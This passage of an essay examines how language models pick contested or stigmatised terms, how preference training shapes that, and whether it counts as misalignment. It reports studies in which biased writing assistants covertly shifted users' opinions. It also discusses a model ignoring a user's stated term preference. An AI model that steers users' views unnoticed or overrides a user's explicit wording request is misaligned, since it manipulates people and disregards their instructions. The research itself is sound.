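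The main objection to Pinker's argument is that some replacements last. Pinker lists "water closet", "toilet", "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory" as tainted terms, yet thirty years later Americans still say "bathroom" and "restroom" without embarrassment. Stigma can also fade without a change of name. Pinker notes that phrases such as "Dutch uncle" began as jibes at a naval rival, and that few Americans now connect them with the Dutch.

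Some evidence also suggests that wording can change attitudes. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (de Vries and Schaub, 2026) describes experiments in which people read AI-generated text about opioid addiction. Stigmatising text made readers more punitive and less willing to support treatment, while destigmatising text made them more compassionate. However, the texts may have differed in more than their labels. Evidence on person-first language, which puts the person before the condition ("a person with an addiction"), is mixed. *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* cites several studies that support its benefits, one that found no effect, and one that found no link between its use and attitudes towards disabled people.

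*Key Terms and Concepts in Alcohol Use and Problems*, which proposes new terms for alcohol problems, responds directly to Pinker's argument. It treats new wording as one part of a wider reform that includes public policy, and so accepts that a new name may not achieve much alone. This position is compatible with Pinker's view that names for minorities will stop changing once those groups have equality and respect.

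### Measuring the cycle in human writing

Kapron-King and Xu (2021), in *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism*, tested an old claim that women use euphemisms more than men and found no support for it. They assembled 106 pairs of terms, each with a euphemism and a harsher "taboo" expression, and counted both in speeches from the United States Congress (1951–2010) and the Canadian Parliament (1951–2018), articles from the New York Times (1987–2007), and Reddit posts (2006–2020). For each period, they calculated the euphemism's share of the pair's total count, a measure that also suits other matched terms.

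Some expressions appear in the list twice, because Kapron-King and Xu included different stages of the cycle. "Illegal immigrant" is the euphemism when they pair it with "illegal alien", but the taboo expression when they pair it with "undocumented immigrant". Invented counts for a newspaper show why a study of the cycle needs both pairs:

| Decade | "Illegal alien" | "Illegal immigrant" | "Undocumented immigrant" | "Illegal immigrant" against "illegal alien" | "Undocumented" against "illegal immigrant" |
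|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Second | 20 | 70 | 10 | 78% | 13% |
| Third | 5 | 35 | 60 | 88% | 63% |

Between the second and third decades, the newspaper's use of "illegal immigrant" halves, but the term's share relative to "illegal alien" still rises. Anyone who tracked only that share would conclude that "illegal immigrant" was still becoming more common.

The method has other weaknesses for this purpose. Kapron-King and Xu kept a pair only if both expressions appeared in at least a tenth of their samples from a source, leaving 32 to 80 pairs per source. This rule removes unreliable figures, but it can also remove pairs in which one term has almost completely replaced the other. The terms in some pairs, such as "income inequality" and "poverty", mean different things, and "weed" may refer to a garden plant.

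Kapron-King and Xu found that men chose "lady", a polite term for women, over "woman" significantly more often than women did in every period of both parliamentary collections, and in 91 per cent of periods in the New York Times. They did not test why. Women may have stopped using the polite term for themselves before men did, in which case a model that learned mostly from men's writing would have kept it for longer.

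### Why a model should lag behind

A base model learns from many years of text at once, so its usage can lag behind current usage even if its newest text is up to date. Suppose a new term first appears in 2015, when it accounts for 10 per cent of references to a condition, and its share rises by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 100 per cent in 2024. If a model's training data contained equal numbers of references from each year between 2005 and 2024, only 27.5 per cent of them would use the new term. Writers last used it that rarely in about 2017, so the model's usage would be roughly seven years out of date when its training ended. The gap would then widen while the model stayed in use.

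Preference training can close this gap or widen it, depending on when the judges made their choices. If 60 per cent of judges prefer the new term and the penalty weight is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the new term by 58, which raises its share from 27.5 to about 96 per cent. If the judgements were made a few years earlier, when 60 per cent still preferred the old term, the new term's share falls below 1 per cent. The date of the preference data can therefore matter more than the date of the text. Developers who reuse answers from earlier models delay the change further, because those answers contain the earlier models' vocabulary.

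Real models should do somewhat better than this calculation suggests. They respond to clues about date and setting, so a prompt that reads like a recent news story tends to get recent terms in response. Developers can also give more weight to recent text or tell a model which terms to use.

### Whose preference counts for autism?

Person-first language for autism ("person with autism") is a good test of whether models keep a term that many of the people it describes have rejected. According to *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, person-first language began in the 1970s, entered everyday use about 20 years later, and remains the standard in most professional training. Its supporters say it separates the person from the disability. Many autistic people object to that separation. *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe* presents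 their argument that it implies autism is a defect to remove, whereas identity-first language ("autistic person") treats autism as part of who someone is, like gender or ethnicity.

Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman surveyed Americans with different connections to autism for *Preferences for identity-first versus person-first language*. The sample of 728 included 299 autistic adults, 87 per cent of whom preferred identity-first language, according to the University of Washington's DO-IT Center's *What are language preferences regarding autism?* (2025). Professionals, friends and family members tended to prefer person-first language, and people with no connection to autism were about evenly split, according to Disability Scoop's *‘Autistic’ Or ‘Person With Autism’?* (2022).

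In preference training, judges with no connection to autism would leave the model's odds of using each form roughly unchanged, because an even split creates no difference in reward. Autism professionals would push the model towards "person with autism", and autistic adults would push it strongly towards "autistic person". A written principle calling for respectful language would leave the choice to the AI judge, which might follow the professional guidelines common in its training text.

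The American result does not apply everywhere. In *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022) asked 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands to choose their preferred term, and 68.3 per cent chose a person-first one. A model that applied an American preference in Dutch would go against the wishes of most of the people it described. The approved term is also changing in English. *Discursive constructions of autism on social media* reports that several journals and professional bodies now recommend the terms that autistic communities prefer. A model that still defaults to "person with autism" might be following current professional training, older guidelines, or both.

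No known study measures whether tuned models write "autistic people" or "people with autism" when the prompt leaves the choice open. In *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) instead varied the wording of the question. They asked four models whether sentences from a collection of 2,400 taken from Reddit were "ableist toward people with autism", "ableist toward autistic people" or "anti-autistic". DeepSeek's results were the most consistent across the three wordings, but all four models were unreliable judges. The task was also hard for people. The human annotators' agreement score was only 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

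### Addiction: knowing the approved term and using it

Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a test of 14 models on 60 prompts about alcohol and drug use. Physicians checked the answers against guidelines from two American research institutes, which advise against terms such as "addict", "alcoholism" and "clean". The physicians found stigmatising language in 35.4 per cent of answers. When the prompt included instructions designed to prevent it, the share fell to 6.3 per cent, a drop of 82 per cent. The hospital group reports an 88 per cent reduction in likelihood, which matches the change in the odds.

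The models could therefore produce the recommended terms but often did not by default. This weakens any simple claim that preference training makes models adopt official vocabulary. However, the test included no base models, so tuning may have either reduced or increased the use of stigmatising language.

The figure depends partly on answer length, since longer answers more often contained a stigmatising term. If every 100 words had a 10 per cent chance of including one, a 100-word answer would fail the test 10 per cent of the time and a 400-word answer 34 per cent of the time, even if the model's choice of words were the same. Rates per mention of the condition would make models easier to compare.

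Models copy some of this language from the prompt. In their review, De Vries and Schaub report that models used "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly often when the user had done so. They also report that models often used person-first language for depression and anxiety but did so much less reliably for addiction, sometimes introducing a stigmatising term the user had not used.

A lag in the training data could contribute to this, but everyday usage is an equally plausible explanation. "Alcoholism" is still a common word, and both institutes behind the guidelines have names that go against their own advice, one containing "Drug Abuse" and the other "Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism". Members of Alcoholics Anonymous also traditionally call themselves alcoholics, a term the guidelines reject.

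Other research tests whether models recognise stigmatising language or euphemisms, but not which terms they would choose in their own writing. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, studied medical records about addiction. Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026), in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, asked GPT-4o whether expressions were euphemisms in particular English and Turkish sentences. "Disabled", for example, can be a euphemism when it describes a veteran but not when it describes a firewall. Across four sets of examples, GPT-4o labelled between 59.2 and 77.0 per cent as euphemistic, when the true proportions ranged from 49.4 to 59.0 per cent. A model that labels too many expressions as euphemisms might be a poor AI judge, because it could reward or penalise a word for a connotation the word does not have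 in that sentence.

### When judges dislike every name

If judges penalise both the old term and the new one, preference training can teach a model to avoid the subject. Suppose that a starting model mentions a condition in 90 per cent of relevant answers, using each of two terms half the time. Using either term lowers the reward by 0.2 compared with leaving the condition out. With a penalty weight of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of leaving it out by about 55, so the share of answers that omit it rises from 10 to 86 per cent. The answers that still mention the condition use each term half the time, so a count that only compares the two terms would not detect the change.

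This could happen even if no individual judge disliked both terms. If half the judges marked down "fat" and the other half marked down "obese", answers using either word would score worse on average than answers using neither. Such disagreement is realistic. *What's in a Word?* (Meadows and Daníelsdóttir, 2016) describes a discussion at a conference on weight stigma, where the panel included researchers, a journal editor and a size-acceptance activist. The participants agreed only that there was no simple answer beyond respecting the wishes of the people concerned.

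People avoid the subject in similar circumstances. In *The Use of Effective Language and Communication in the Management of Obesity*, Auckburally, Davies and Logue (2021) found that health professionals were reluctant to discuss weight with patients partly because they feared causing offence. Patients disliked "fat" and "obese" but accepted neutral terms such as "weight". A model could also use neutral terms, since a sentence about someone's weight can raise the subject without labelling the person.

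Rizvi and colleagues cite research in which toxicity detectors classified any text about disability as toxic. Some reward models also give low scores to names for groups of people. But no known study has tested whether training on such scores makes a model less likely to mention disability or obesity when relevant.

### Does tuning soften bad news?

If preference training generally taught models to spare people's feelings, it could lead them to choose the gentlest term available. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of tact with short scenes. In one, a baker asks an expert about a cake, and the model is told the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars. The model then chooses what the expert would say from four descriptive words and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind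 about a one-star cake tend to choose an indirect answer such as "not amazing".

The researchers analysed the choices with a formula that psychologists developed for polite speech. The probability of choosing a remark $u$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha U(u)}$, where

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u).$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ is high if the listener can work out the real rating from the remark, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ is high if the remark leads the listener to expect a good rating. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to display. $\alpha$ controls how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The researchers could estimate the three weights, written $\omega$, by fitting the formula to a model's choices.

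They tracked these weights while training Qwen and Llama models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model separately on two collections of preference judgements, using either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model, for a total of eight combinations. The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, in which people judged helpfulness and harmlessness, produced a higher weight on the listener's feelings than UltraFeedback, a synthetic collection that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. The starting model had a more lasting effect than the collection or the training method. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama did.

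So the direction of the shift depends on the data, and the study does not support the idea that all preference training softens bad news. It also cannot show the full effect of tuning, because both models had been instruction-tuned before the experiment. Because the models chose from fixed options, the results do not show whether they would use more euphemisms in their own prose.

When the researchers told commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, the models gave less weight to being informative and more to appearing kind. Their choices changed more than those of people given similar goals. A study of euphemism in models therefore has to keep both the tone and the vocabulary of the prompt constant.

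### Words that sound like AI

Words associated with chatbots can acquire a stigma too. "Retarded" became an insult because of attitudes towards the people it described, whereas "delve" describes an ordinary activity and is stigmatized because readers suspect that a machine wrote the sentence. Juzek and Ward suggested that this is one reason their raters tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

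Some people now change their writing to avoid that suspicion. In the preface to the doctoral dissertation *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) says that no AI helped to write it, but that a detection tool might conclude otherwise. Rizvi describes censoring the prose and choosing simpler language to sound more "human". This is one writer's experience, so it does not show how common the habit is.

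Removing a conspicuous word from a model can make another one conspicuous. Suppose a model introduces a topic with "delve into" 30 per cent of the time, "explore" 30 per cent, "examine" 20 per cent and "investigate" 20 per cent. If developers suppress "delve into" and the other probabilities keep their proportions, "explore" rises to 43 per cent. Readers who see "explore" often enough may treat it as the new sign of a chatbot. Judges might then mark it down, and later training would shift the model towards "examine" or "investigate".

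This cycle could be faster than the one for disability terms, because a developer can suppress a word with a single instruction, as OpenAI did with the names of creatures in Codex. It could also be easier to stop, because readers would have no particular word to associate with a model that varied its wording as much as human writers do. A new name for a stigmatised condition, by contrast, still refers to that condition, so it can take on the same stigma.

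## Are these shifts misalignment, or the transmission of values?

A change in a model's vocabulary may be misalignment or acceptable depending on whether we judge it by what the developer intended, what the user asked for, what the audience expects, or whether the words influence users without their noticing. Whether training transmits values is a separate question, because a word can fail all of these tests without expressing a value.

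### Four tests of misalignment

Testing a word against the developer's intention requires a record of that intention. Anthropic says it publishes its constitution partly so that people can see which of Claude's behaviours the company wants. For most words, no developer has stated an intention. The test can also approve word choices it shouldn't, because if a company deliberately trained its model to use one political party's terms, those terms would match the company's intention.

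The user's request is a better guide when it is specific. Someone who asks a model to correct the grammar of a letter has not asked for new vocabulary, whereas a user who wants a summary of a court ruling has left the wording to the model, so almost any accurate term fits the request.

Juzek and Ward define a model as misaligned for a target group, meaning the people it addresses, when its output does not match their opinions, values or expectations. The same sentence can be aligned for one group and misaligned for another, so applying this definition requires naming the group and finding out what it expects.

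Showing hidden influence requires evidence that a word changes what users think or write without their noticing. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic's constitution treats an influence as a red flag for manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing it or expects the person to be upset on learning of it. A model can have a trained preference for a word without trying to influence anyone, but the second condition still applies. Users can see the word "undocumented" in an answer but not how often the model chooses it over the alternatives, just as users could not see the models' own positions in the advice that Pradhan and colleagues studied. Under the constitution, Claude should also think of its replies as policies, because many people send similar messages. Using "undocumented" once is trivial, but using it in most answers about immigration might not be.

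### Five cases

The table shows whether each test would count five uses of a word as misalignment.

| Case | Developer's intention | User's request | Norms of the people addressed | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" in an abstract | Probably | No | Yes, for readers who dislike it | No known effect on opinion |
| "Goblin" in a coding answer | Yes | Yes | Some users enjoyed it, others complained | No |
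| "Undocumented" in a neutral answer | Depends what the developer considers neutral | Only if the user wanted a term both sides accept | Depends on the reader's politics | Possible, but untested |
| "Undocumented" in an essay for deportation | Unclear | Yes, if the user wanted that side's usual language | Yes for committed supporters, perhaps not for undecided readers | Possible, but untested |
| Person-first language for someone who rejects it | Unclear without a rule | Yes, if the person has said so | Yes for that person, no for many professionals | No |

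"Goblin" is the clearest departure from a developer's intention, since OpenAI wrote that it had rewarded creature metaphors "unknowingly". It is also the most harmless of the five. A neutral answer containing "undocumented" could satisfy the developer, the user and most readers, but it would be the more serious case if the term gradually changed opinions. A test based on intention would therefore flag "goblin" and could miss "undocumented".

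The essay for deportation brings two of Anthropic's aims for Claude into conflict. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and also to prefer neutral terms where possible, but an advocate's best case may need the advocate's own vocabulary. "Where possible" leaves room for that vocabulary, but the constitution does not specify which aim should take priority.

Whether person-first language counts as misalignment can change during a conversation. If a user asks about "autism at work" without saying more, a model that writes "people with autism" isn't going against any request. Once the user writes "I'm autistic, please don't call me a person with autism", a model that uses the same phrase is ignoring an instruction. The user notices this immediately, so the influence isn't hidden, but that hardly makes it more acceptable.

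### Do judges prefer the words?

The argument that preference training transmits values has four premises: judges prefer certain words, their preference reflects a value, training carries that value into the model, and readers take it up. Evidence that models and readers adopt the words supports the conclusion only if they also adopt the value.

There is little direct evidence that judges prefer the words, since the result from Juzek and Ward's raters is compatible with no preference.

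People often prefer whole texts by tuned models. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph on each of three political propositions. A model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own version from the person's agreement rating, bullet points or finished paragraph, and the person could edit the result. Writers preferred the model's version to their own in 63 per cent of 4,503 cases. But they could have liked its clarity, extra arguments or tone, so this is weak evidence about their preferences for individual words.

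### Does the preference reflect a value?

Even a real preference for "intricate" might not reflect a value. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text use certain words as a sign of quality. They also point out that raters tend to be young, and that nearly all the overused words were becoming more common before chatbots arrived. Raters might therefore simply favour newer usage. Juzek and Ward tested neither explanation. Giving the same pairs of abstracts to specialists with plenty of time would help test the first. If the specialists didn't prefer the fancier words, the original raters were probably using those words as a shortcut for judging quality.

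Some recorded choices may not be preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person had sometimes rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

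These classifications apply only to ratings that had already conflicted. About four in five repeated ratings were less than 15 points apart, so most were reasonably stable.

PluriHarms is more relevant to vocabulary because it compared requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, a person's harm scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The 281 comparisons involved only three pairs of requests, so the percentage may not be typical. But if wording can change a judgement of harm this much, it can also change which of two answers a person prefers without reflecting any value they hold.

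Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency was systematic. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, since a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

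Preference data can be useful even when raters' answers are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that a model could reasonably learn. But totals don't show whether raters have weak preferences or are guessing. If raters choose texts with "crucial" 52.4 per cent of the time, they might all slightly prefer the word, or a fifth of them might choose it 62 per cent of the time while the rest guess. A reward model trained on the totals would learn the same small preference in both cases, and a weak penalty would amplify it equally.

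Consistent raters can still interpret the same criterion differently. A "helpful" answer may be informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another, and something to act on to a third. "Respectful" is at least as ambiguous. Two raters could both value respect and still choose different names for the same group, so a preference for a term does not show which value produced it.

### Does training carry the value as well as the word?

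Training can teach a model to prefer a word, but the word can spread to answers that lack the quality the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI's models, for example, also mentioned goblins when nobody had asked for playfulness.

A transmitted value should affect more than one word. Suppose judges reward "undocumented immigrant" out of sympathy for the people it names. If the model acquires that sympathy, it should also mention immigrants' interests more often, or treat them more favourably in questions where neither this term nor an alternative comes up. If only the term changes, the model has learned a convention. No known study has compared models in this way before and after preference training.

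Some of a model's apparent values are already present in its base model. Llama favors words of individual achievement, while Gemma favors words of relationship. Christian and colleagues found that this difference already existed in the base models. A researcher who saw it only in the tuned versions might wrongly attribute it to the raters.

### AI-associated words in unscripted speech

Written text is poor evidence that people have adopted a chatbot's vocabulary, because they may have pasted in its output. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore used conversational podcasts on science and technology. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 shows, totalling 22.1 million words, with equal numbers of episodes from each show before and after 2022. In the podcasts, they found 20 of the 34 words that earlier research had associated with chatbots. For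 comparison, they also tracked 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve".

Of the 20 words, 14 became more common and six less common. The rises were significant for "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant", while "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 occurrences per million, which was not significant. To combine the words, Anderson and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the changes, giving each word the weight

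$$k_w = \min\left(20,\ \frac{1}{1/f_{\text{post}} + 1/f_{\text{pre}}}\right),$$

where $f$ is the number of times the word occurs in each period. The cap of 20 stops very common words from dominating. They report an average of 0.210, equivalent to a 23 per cent rise (z = 3.7), and an insignificant 0.033 for the synonyms.

With the same weights, the rates they publish for each word give a smaller average rise, about 0.15 on the log scale, or 16 per cent. The published average is 0.06 higher. The later half contains about 6 per cent more words, which would add the same amount to a comparison of raw counts, so the published average seems to compare counts rather than rates. After correction, z is about 2.6, and it falls to about 2 after allowing for variation among the 20 words. The synonyms show a slight fall. The rise is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figures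 suggest.

Changes in what people discussed could explain some of the increase. The Lex Fridman podcast supplied about 21 per cent of the words in the earlier sample and 31 per cent in the later one, because its episodes became longer. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that "align" may have become more common because guests were discussing AI alignment. They leave the cause open, since many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Chatbots might have accelerated a change that would have happened anyway.

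A much larger study gives better evidence of causation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of conversation in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they later extended with podcasts up to April 2026. They used a classifier to remove scripted speech. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other words that matched the word's trend in use before ChatGPT's launch. The mixture's trend after the launch estimates how the word's use would have changed without ChatGPT.

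In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 per cent above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the launch (95 per cent interval 22 to 63). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 showed an upward trend, although the evidence was strong for only 13. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 false launch dates, all early enough that the follow-up period ended before ChatGPT's release. The average trend for those dates was close to zero, which is evidence against the words simply continuing an earlier rise.

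"Delve" later fell to 15 per cent below its estimate in the same podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as an AI word, and that OpenAI reduced its use in later models. If so, people can reject a word when they recognise where it came from, but they have less reason to notice a term that newspapers and style guides also use.

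An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change the words someone uses. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The random assignment makes it clear that the chatbot caused the difference, but the test came minutes after the game, so it does not show a lasting habit.

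Both studies measured words, not values. To show that a value has spread, researchers have to measure opinions, because people can change their words without changing their opinions, and the reverse. Someone who starts saying "mug" instead of "cup" hasn't changed their values. "Undocumented immigrant" could spread among people who favour deportation without changing their minds, and someone could come to oppose deportation but keep saying "illegal immigrant".

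### Can a writing assistant change its users' opinions?

Writing assistants can change opinions when they supply arguments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a later survey.

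*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci's team at Cornell University, found the same kind of effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions on issues including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Users' views moved towards the assistant's by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Views shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports that most users were unaware of the bias and that the suggestions had a stronger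 effect than static text.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one possible mechanism, based on an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. Writers stopped searching their own memories for ideas and instead evaluated and developed the ones the assistant suggested. Even if they rejected a suggestion, they could still spend their time on the topic it raised.

These experiments meet both requirements of the hidden-influence test: users' opinions changed, and users were unaware of the influence. But the assistants had a stance, and they suggested reasons as well as words. An assistant that replaced "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants" in a user's sentence would be doing much less. A direct experiment would compare two assistants that offered the same arguments at the same points and differed only in that term. If users' opinions on immigration then diverged,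 the wording would be the cause, but if only their vocabulary diverged, they would have adopted the term without the value.

### Is it only a change of register?

Many of these shifts look like a change of register, the level of formality that suits an occasion. All 34 words that Anderson and colleagues began with belong to formal or academic English, and none of the words at the top of Juzek and Ward's list is politically contested. A tuned model may write "underscore" for much the same reason that an official writes "commence". If so, it is an exaggeration to speak of values. Register explains "delve" well, but it does not explain a preference between "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal immigrant", because both terms can appear in formal prose.

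The best reply is that readers judge people by their register. Röttger and colleagues showed 10,017 readers the writers' own paragraphs and the AI-assisted ones, without mentioning AI. On 100-point scales, readers judged the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident. They also thought these writers were better educated (odds ratio 5.3) and richer (4.4). With AI assistance, angry writers seemed less angry and more hopeful, which could matter to someone with a real grievance.

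Some of these effects came from content. When a model received only a rating of agreement and had to invent the reasons, the average change across 20 scales was 10.5 points. When it rewrote the writer's full paragraph, the change was 4.8 points. Nearly half of the effect therefore remained when the writer had supplied the arguments, although a model can add or drop arguments even in a rewrite.

Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average, but they edited the AI paragraphs only 23 per cent of the time. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such distortions changed neither how often people edited nor how often they preferred the AI version. Presenting the AI as having values might work better than these warnings. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied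 less on an autocomplete assistant presented this way.

The researchers also struggled to remove the unwanted effect without losing something that writers liked. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. They then had it write several versions and used reward models to pick the one least likely to change how extreme the writer seemed. This cut the distortion by 55 per cent, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent. The selected versions also made writers seem less confident and less clear, and readers tend to associate confidence and clarity with strong opinions.

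The AI-assisted paragraphs were also slightly more persuasive. They moved readers 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's position than human paragraphs did, and 2.9 points further where AI had changed perceptions of the writer most. Röttger and colleagues conclude that this distortion drives the effect. But AI changed perceptions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and it is also easier to be more persuasive than a weak paragraph.

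So register can affect how readers see a writer and perhaps what they believe, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But the readers moved towards a position that the writer already held, so the assistant was amplifying its users' opinions rather than transmitting judges' values. The study also had no base models, so it cannot show how much of this effect comes from preference training.

### Whose norms should count?

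Technology companies often recruit raters in Africa and Southeast Asia, while most public criticism of words like "delve" has come from richer countries. Juzek and Ward call this a reversal, because influence over English has mostly run in the opposite direction. If the raters do prefer such words, people who complain that ChatGPT writes badly may partly be complaining about the raters' English. Anderson and colleagues add that "misalignment" is ambiguous when a model reflects the real preferences of people other than its users.

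This argument has weaknesses besides the doubt about what the raters prefer. Juzek and Ward found no support for the idea that the words come from raters' regional English. Raters also follow instructions and have precarious jobs, so their choices may reflect what they think an employer wants. When an AI model does the judging, the answers may not express the preferences of any such community.

Developers are responsible for their products, which gives them a claim to set defaults but not to decide what is respectful or neutral. Users have a stronger claim over text that will carry their names, but their preferences can be hard to identify. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study said they did not want to seem more extreme, then chose paragraphs that made them seem more extreme. Training a model on their choices would produce a different result from training it on their stated wishes.

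The people a term describes have the best claim to choose it, because a bad term harms them, but they may disagree with each other. Most autistic adults in the American survey described earlier preferred "autistic person", while most in the Dutch survey preferred a person-first term. A majority preference can justify a default, but not overriding an individual who has asked for a different term. Immigration terms are harder to choose, because the choice is part of a dispute over law in which other citizens also have a stake. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, so the test of intention for its models already includes the norms of opposing groups, though there may be no single term that satisfies all of them.

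Who should decide which word a model uses depends on the kind of word. Users could reasonably decide whether it uses "delve", and the person being described could reasonably decide whether it uses "autistic". For "undocumented", a model could describe how someone entered the country or say that the term is disputed.

### Should developers publish rules on terms?

Published rules would make several of these disputes easier to resolve. If a developer stated that its model should write "autistic person" in English unless the user prefers otherwise, anyone could check whether the model complied and object to the rule itself. Without a rule, the model still has a default, but it may have come from how an AI judge scored respectfulness or from a quirk in the preference data. A published rule would also show that the developer chose the default deliberately. "Goblin" was an accident, but nobody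 outside the company can tell whether a model favors "undocumented" by accident or by design.

The main objection is that such rules would give a few companies unusual control over public language. A newspaper's style guide covers only that newspaper, and readers can compare that paper with others. A rule for a popular chatbot would affect letters, essays and speeches by millions of people, often without their knowledge. A rule could also be slightly biased, and training a model to follow it closely would make the biased usage nearly uniform.

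In the blog post *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi accepts that the constitution will need revision but points out that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. Control over revisions matters more for vocabulary than for most subjects, because approved terms go out of date. A rule written in October 2012 might have approved "illegal immigrant" on the Associated Press's authority and would have been out of date by April 2013.

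A general instruction such as "use neutral terms" leaves the contested choices to the model. A list of words makes those choices visible, but it has to be revised more often. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting the list to terms in serious dispute, giving the authority and date for each one, and exempting quotations and essays that argue for one side. Users would also need a simple way to choose another term, since even a published default is imposed on anyone who cannot change it.
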